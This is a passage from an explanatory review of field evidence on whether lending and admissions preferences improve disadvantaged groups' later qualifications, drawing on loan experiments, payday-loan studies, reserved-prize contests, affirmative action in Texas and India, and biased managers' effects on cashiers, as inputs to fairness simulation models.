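Everyone in the experiment had a job when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people stay in work, perhaps by paying for transport. Applicants whose applications were reconsidered also reported somewhat more stress. On balance, the results support the assumption that acceptance helps, at least for people just below a lender's cut-off.

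The credit scores are less informative. Of the borderline borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of borrowers approved in the usual way. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a borrower with a 71.5% chance of repaying gains about 11 points from a loan. Only about half of the people given a second look got a loan, so the group's average score would rise by five or six points. Karlan and Zinman found no change, but their estimate does not rule out a fall of 11 points, so a rise of five or six would probably have been too small to detect. The loans also gave a score to some people who would otherwise have had none, which makes the two sets of scores harder to compare.

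The borderline loans earned the lender about $32 each, less than its ordinary loans but still a profit. In most of the models, a profit-seeking lender already accepts every applicant it can profit from, so a fairness rule can only reduce its profit in the current round. This lender was turning away profitable applicants, and a rule that added loans at such a lender could initially raise both its profit and borrowers' prospects.

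However, nobody lent to the 705 people whom the officers considered clearly bad risks. When group B is small, a lender under demographic parity may lend to people far down B's ranking, and the experiment provides no evidence about borrowers at that level.

### When the loan itself lowers the score

In Liu and colleagues' model, a borrower's score falls only after a default. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, found that taking out an expensive loan can itself lower the score. They studied 51,355 first-time applicants to a British lender between 2012 and 2015. The average loan was £288, at an annual rate above 700%, and most of the loans were made before the UK capped the cost of such credit in January 2015.

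Within each store, chance largely determined which loan officer handled an application, and some officers approved more people than others. Liberman and colleagues could therefore compare similar applicants who had different chances of getting a loan. For the average applicant, taking the loan lowered the credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter, or about 25 points from an average starting score of 539. Borrowers' repayment records did not get worse in that quarter.

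The final version of the study, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2020), reports that the loan also reduced later credit from banks but had no effect on later repayment. Credit probably fell because banks and credit bureaus treat an expensive loan as a sign of financial trouble. Borrowers' scores fell while their qualifications, as the models define them, stayed the same. If members of group B use such lenders more often, their scores could fall further behind A's without any change in q_A or q_B, though Liberman and colleagues did not compare groups in this way.

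The loan had no such effect on people who already looked risky. The lender had a minimum score for standard approval, and applicants just above it were about 25 percentage points more likely to get a loan than those just below. The two groups' credit scores were no different afterwards, either immediately or a year later. So the loan harmed applicants who had a better reputation to lose, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model a loan does most harm to the people least likely to repay.

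Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, also compare applicants on either side of lenders' cut-offs, but reach a less favourable conclusion about people near them. Their data cover 99% of the payday loans that British lenders approved over two years, matched to borrowers' credit files. A loan briefly eased a cash shortage, but it led people to borrow more elsewhere, and defaults then rose and stayed higher.

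Accepting applicants just below the cutoff therefore helped workers in South Africa, made little difference at one British lender and did harm in the wider British payday market. The cost of the loans and what people used them for may explain some of the difference. The mixed results make it hard to defend a single set of transition rates for all lending. All three studies also concern small, expensive loans, so they are weak evidence about mortgages or ordinary bank credit, which lending simulations are often meant to represent.

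A loan's effect on a borrower's credit score also depends on what the credit bureau records. Liberman and colleagues mention an American study in which payday loans had no effect on later scores, and note that American payday lenders don't report to the main credit bureaus.

### Do preferences make students work less?

*Affirmative Action and Its Mythology* (Fryer and Loury, 2005) explains that preferences could reduce effort by making hard work less necessary for success, or increase it by putting within reach a place that had seemed unattainable.

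Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, tested how easier or harder access to prizes affects how much students practise. They offered students in grades five to eight cash prizes for the best results in a maths exam and tracked their practice on a maths website. Students in neighbouring grades competed with each other, and the younger ones, who had a year less of maths, represented group B. The researchers randomly assigned some students to compete for one common set of prizes and others to a contest that reserved a proportional share of the prizes for the younger grade.

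Most of the younger students studied more and did better in the exam when prizes were reserved for them. The most able of them did worse, but their average score as a group still rose.

An accompanying theoretical paper, *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2020), attributes this pattern to changes in who competes with whom. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger students compete for 50 equal prizes, and only the best five younger students can beat enough of the older ones to win. The student ranked 30th in the younger grade has little reason to study. If the younger grade gets 25 prizes of its own, that student narrowly misses one and might win with a few more hours of practice. But the best student in the younger grade no longer has to compete with the older ones and can win with less work.

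The same group therefore showed both effects that Zhang and colleagues describe, the leg-up and the lack of motivation, at the same time. The stronger effect for each student depended on how far that student was from winning. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, training raises every worker's chance of promotion by the same amount.

The contest also differs from their patronising equilibrium, in which employers fill a quota with workers who failed a test and whom the employers can't rank. In the contest, a better exam result always improves a student's position within the group, so students still have a reason to try. This suggests that a quota is less likely to discourage effort if the institution can rank its candidates and rewards the better ones. But the students competed for cash over a short period, and there was no stereotype about the younger grade for the quota to strengthen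 or remove.

### Schools before and after a change in admissions

Evidence from American high schools also suggests that easier access encourages effort. In 2003, a Supreme Court ruling allowed public universities in three states to consider race in admissions again. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, found that the gaps between racial groups in grades, attendance and college applications then narrowed in Texas. The minority students who improved were mainly in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the ruling most increased the reward for studying.

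This can be reconciled with the maths contest, in which the ablest students put in less effort, because the top half of the distribution in Texas includes many students for whom a selective university had been just out of reach. They are more like the student ranked 30th in the example than the one ranked first. Students in the bottom half were probably too far from admission for the change to matter much.

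Akhtari and colleagues also used national SAT data and found positive effects for both white and minority students. That is encouraging, because several of the models reach equality partly by making group A less qualified. However, the study measures preparation for college, and better grades at school don't guarantee that more students will graduate.

Texas already guaranteed a place at its public universities to students in the top tenth of their high-school class. The ruling therefore added racial preferences to a policy that favoured students at schools with few white pupils. Students might respond differently in a state without such a guarantee.

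If the 2023 ruling against racial preferences has the opposite effect on students to the one seen in Texas, the gaps in high school should widen again. It will take time to find out, because the first students to spend all of high school under the ruling will not graduate until 2027. College enrolment is a poor measure of students' preparation, because the ruling changed which applicants colleges accept, even if the applicants' preparation stayed the same.

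The response could also be more complicated than a reversal. Fryer and Loury argue that colleges that can't consider race may try to keep their student body diverse by, for example, putting less weight on tests and more on extracurricular activities. Every applicant then has less reason to acquire the skills that tests measure. Guaranteeing admission to the top students at each school gives families a reason to choose a school or course where the competition is weaker. A rule that ignores group membership can therefore change q_A as well as q_B.

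### Reserved places in India

India reserves some college places and government jobs for historically disadvantaged groups, including a large category called the Other Backward Classes. Khanna (2020), in *Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?*, estimates that these policies led the average student from an eligible minority to stay in education about 0.8 years longer.

Khanna compared eligible groups with ineligible ones, and people young enough to change their schooling plans with people who were too old. Khanna also used differences between states. According to UC San Diego's *Affirmative action incentivizes high schoolers to perform better, new research shows*, Karnataka reserves more places relative to its eligible population than Madhya Pradesh does. Together, these comparisons make it less likely that some other change in Indian schooling explains the result.

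These findings contrast with Fang and Norman's model of Malaysia, in which well-paid public jobs that don't reward skill make training less worthwhile. The difference may arise because many government jobs in India require a certain level of schooling. Reservation reduces the competition for these jobs, but students who drop out before reaching that level still can't get one.

Khanna also suggests that students may be encouraged by seeing people like them benefit. This would support Mouzannar and colleagues' assumption that people respond to how an institution treats their group, not only to decisions about themselves. But the estimate of 0.8 years combines the effect of role models with that of better personal prospects. The difference matters because, if role models have an effect, a policy that people can see working may keep its effect after the places are no longer reserved.

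*Affirmative action, education and gender* (Cassan, 2019) found that preferences for the Scheduled Castes, who historically faced the most severe exclusion, mainly improved literacy and secondary schooling. The gain in literacy suggests that the benefits can reach people far below the cut-off for a reserved university place, although Scheduled Caste status can also bring scholarships and other direct help.

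In 2008, India reserved 27% of the places at centrally funded colleges for the Other Backward Classes. Bhattacharjee (2018), in *Spillovers in Affirmative Action*, found that their college enrolment rose by 2.9 percentage points relative to other groups. The reserved places would have raised enrolment somewhat even if students had prepared exactly as before. In the models' terms, enrolment is a selection rate. Extra schooling before college is closer to a qualification, though it is an imperfect measure because a student can spend another year at school and learn little.

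### Cashiers and their managers

In Coate and Loury's model, low expectations discourage training. They might also affect how well people use the skills they already have. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, looked for this effect in 34 shops of a French grocery chain. They followed 204 new cashiers, 28% of whom had names that suggested North African or sub-Saharan African origin (group B here).

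A computer scheduled the shifts, and cashiers had no say in which manager they worked with. Glover and colleagues measured managers' bias with a test that times how quickly people associate North African names with words such as "incompetent". They compared how each cashier performed under different managers. The table shows the change for cashiers in group B, relative to the others, when a manager's bias was one standard deviation higher.

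| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Change for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 percentage point |
| Time at work compared with schedule | About as scheduled | −3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | +1.2 seconds |

The effects on speed are small, but absences matter more, because a new cashier can lose the job after three. Glover and colleagues estimate that managers' bias reduced the pay of B's cashiers by about 2.5%, because those cashiers spent less time at work.

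Glover and colleagues conclude that the biased managers probably interacted less with B's cashiers, and that the cashiers made less effort as a result. In a later survey, these cashiers were less likely to remember the biased managers and said that these managers gave them cleaning duties less often. They did not report that the managers disliked them, so open hostility does not seem to explain the lower effort.

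Over all shifts, the two groups performed about equally well, but on days with unbiased managers, B's cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers than A's. The firm may have set a higher hiring standard for B after learning that B's cashiers performed less well than their qualifications suggested. Someone who compared only average performance would miss both the managers' effect and any higher standard.

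A rule that equalised hiring rates would not change the managers' behaviour, at least at first. The effect was concentrated in shops with fewer minority workers, so hiring more minority workers might eventually weaken it. But those shops may also differ in other ways.

The measure of bias is imprecise, and managers took the test an average of 17 months after the shifts. The comparison also can't detect whether biased managers teach cashiers from group B less, because a cashier brings the same skills to every shift. The study is therefore good evidence that low expectations reduce performance during a shift, but it doesn't establish that they reduce q_B in later rounds.

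### From measured responses to transition rates

None of these studies followed two groups until their qualification rates settled. Akhtari and colleagues came closest by measuring gaps that narrowed, but a gap can narrow for years and then stop before it closes. Researchers could in principle use the models to project later rounds if they knew the transition rates.

The South African experiment comes closest to measuring one of the differences that matter. If "qualified" means having a job, all the applicants were qualified at the start, so the experiment compares T11, the chance of staying qualified after an acceptance, with T10, the chance after a rejection. Doubling the effects in the table gives the approximate effect of a loan, which raised the chance of having a job by about 22 percentage points on one measure and reduced the chance of leaving a job by about six on the other. The 20-point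 difference assumed in the first worked example is near the top of this range.

Having a job is only a rough guide to whether someone would repay a loan. The experiment also provides no estimate of T01 or T00, the rates at which unqualified people become qualified, because nobody in it was out of work at the start.

To predict whether two groups would converge, researchers would need all four rates for each group, which would take a much larger experiment. If they divided 787 people evenly between groups A and B, and then between acceptance and refusal, and about 70% were qualified afterwards, the difference between A's response and B's would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. That threshold would rise to about 26 points if officers carried out only half of the approvals, as in South Africa. Much smaller differences can determine whether demographic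 parity leaves A or B ahead in Zhang and colleagues' model.

Even accurate transition rates might mislead if people's responses depend on how many others in their group succeed. In the invented curve used earlier, the next qualification rate is 3s² − 2s³, where s is the group's selection rate. Raising s from 10% to 15% increases the next qualification rate by only about three points, so the improvement would fade once the extra selections stopped. Raising s from 45% to 50% increases it by 7.5 points, enough for the improvement to lead to further improvement. An experiment in a group with a low selection rate could therefore measure the response there correctly and still badly underestimate the effect of a larger intervention.
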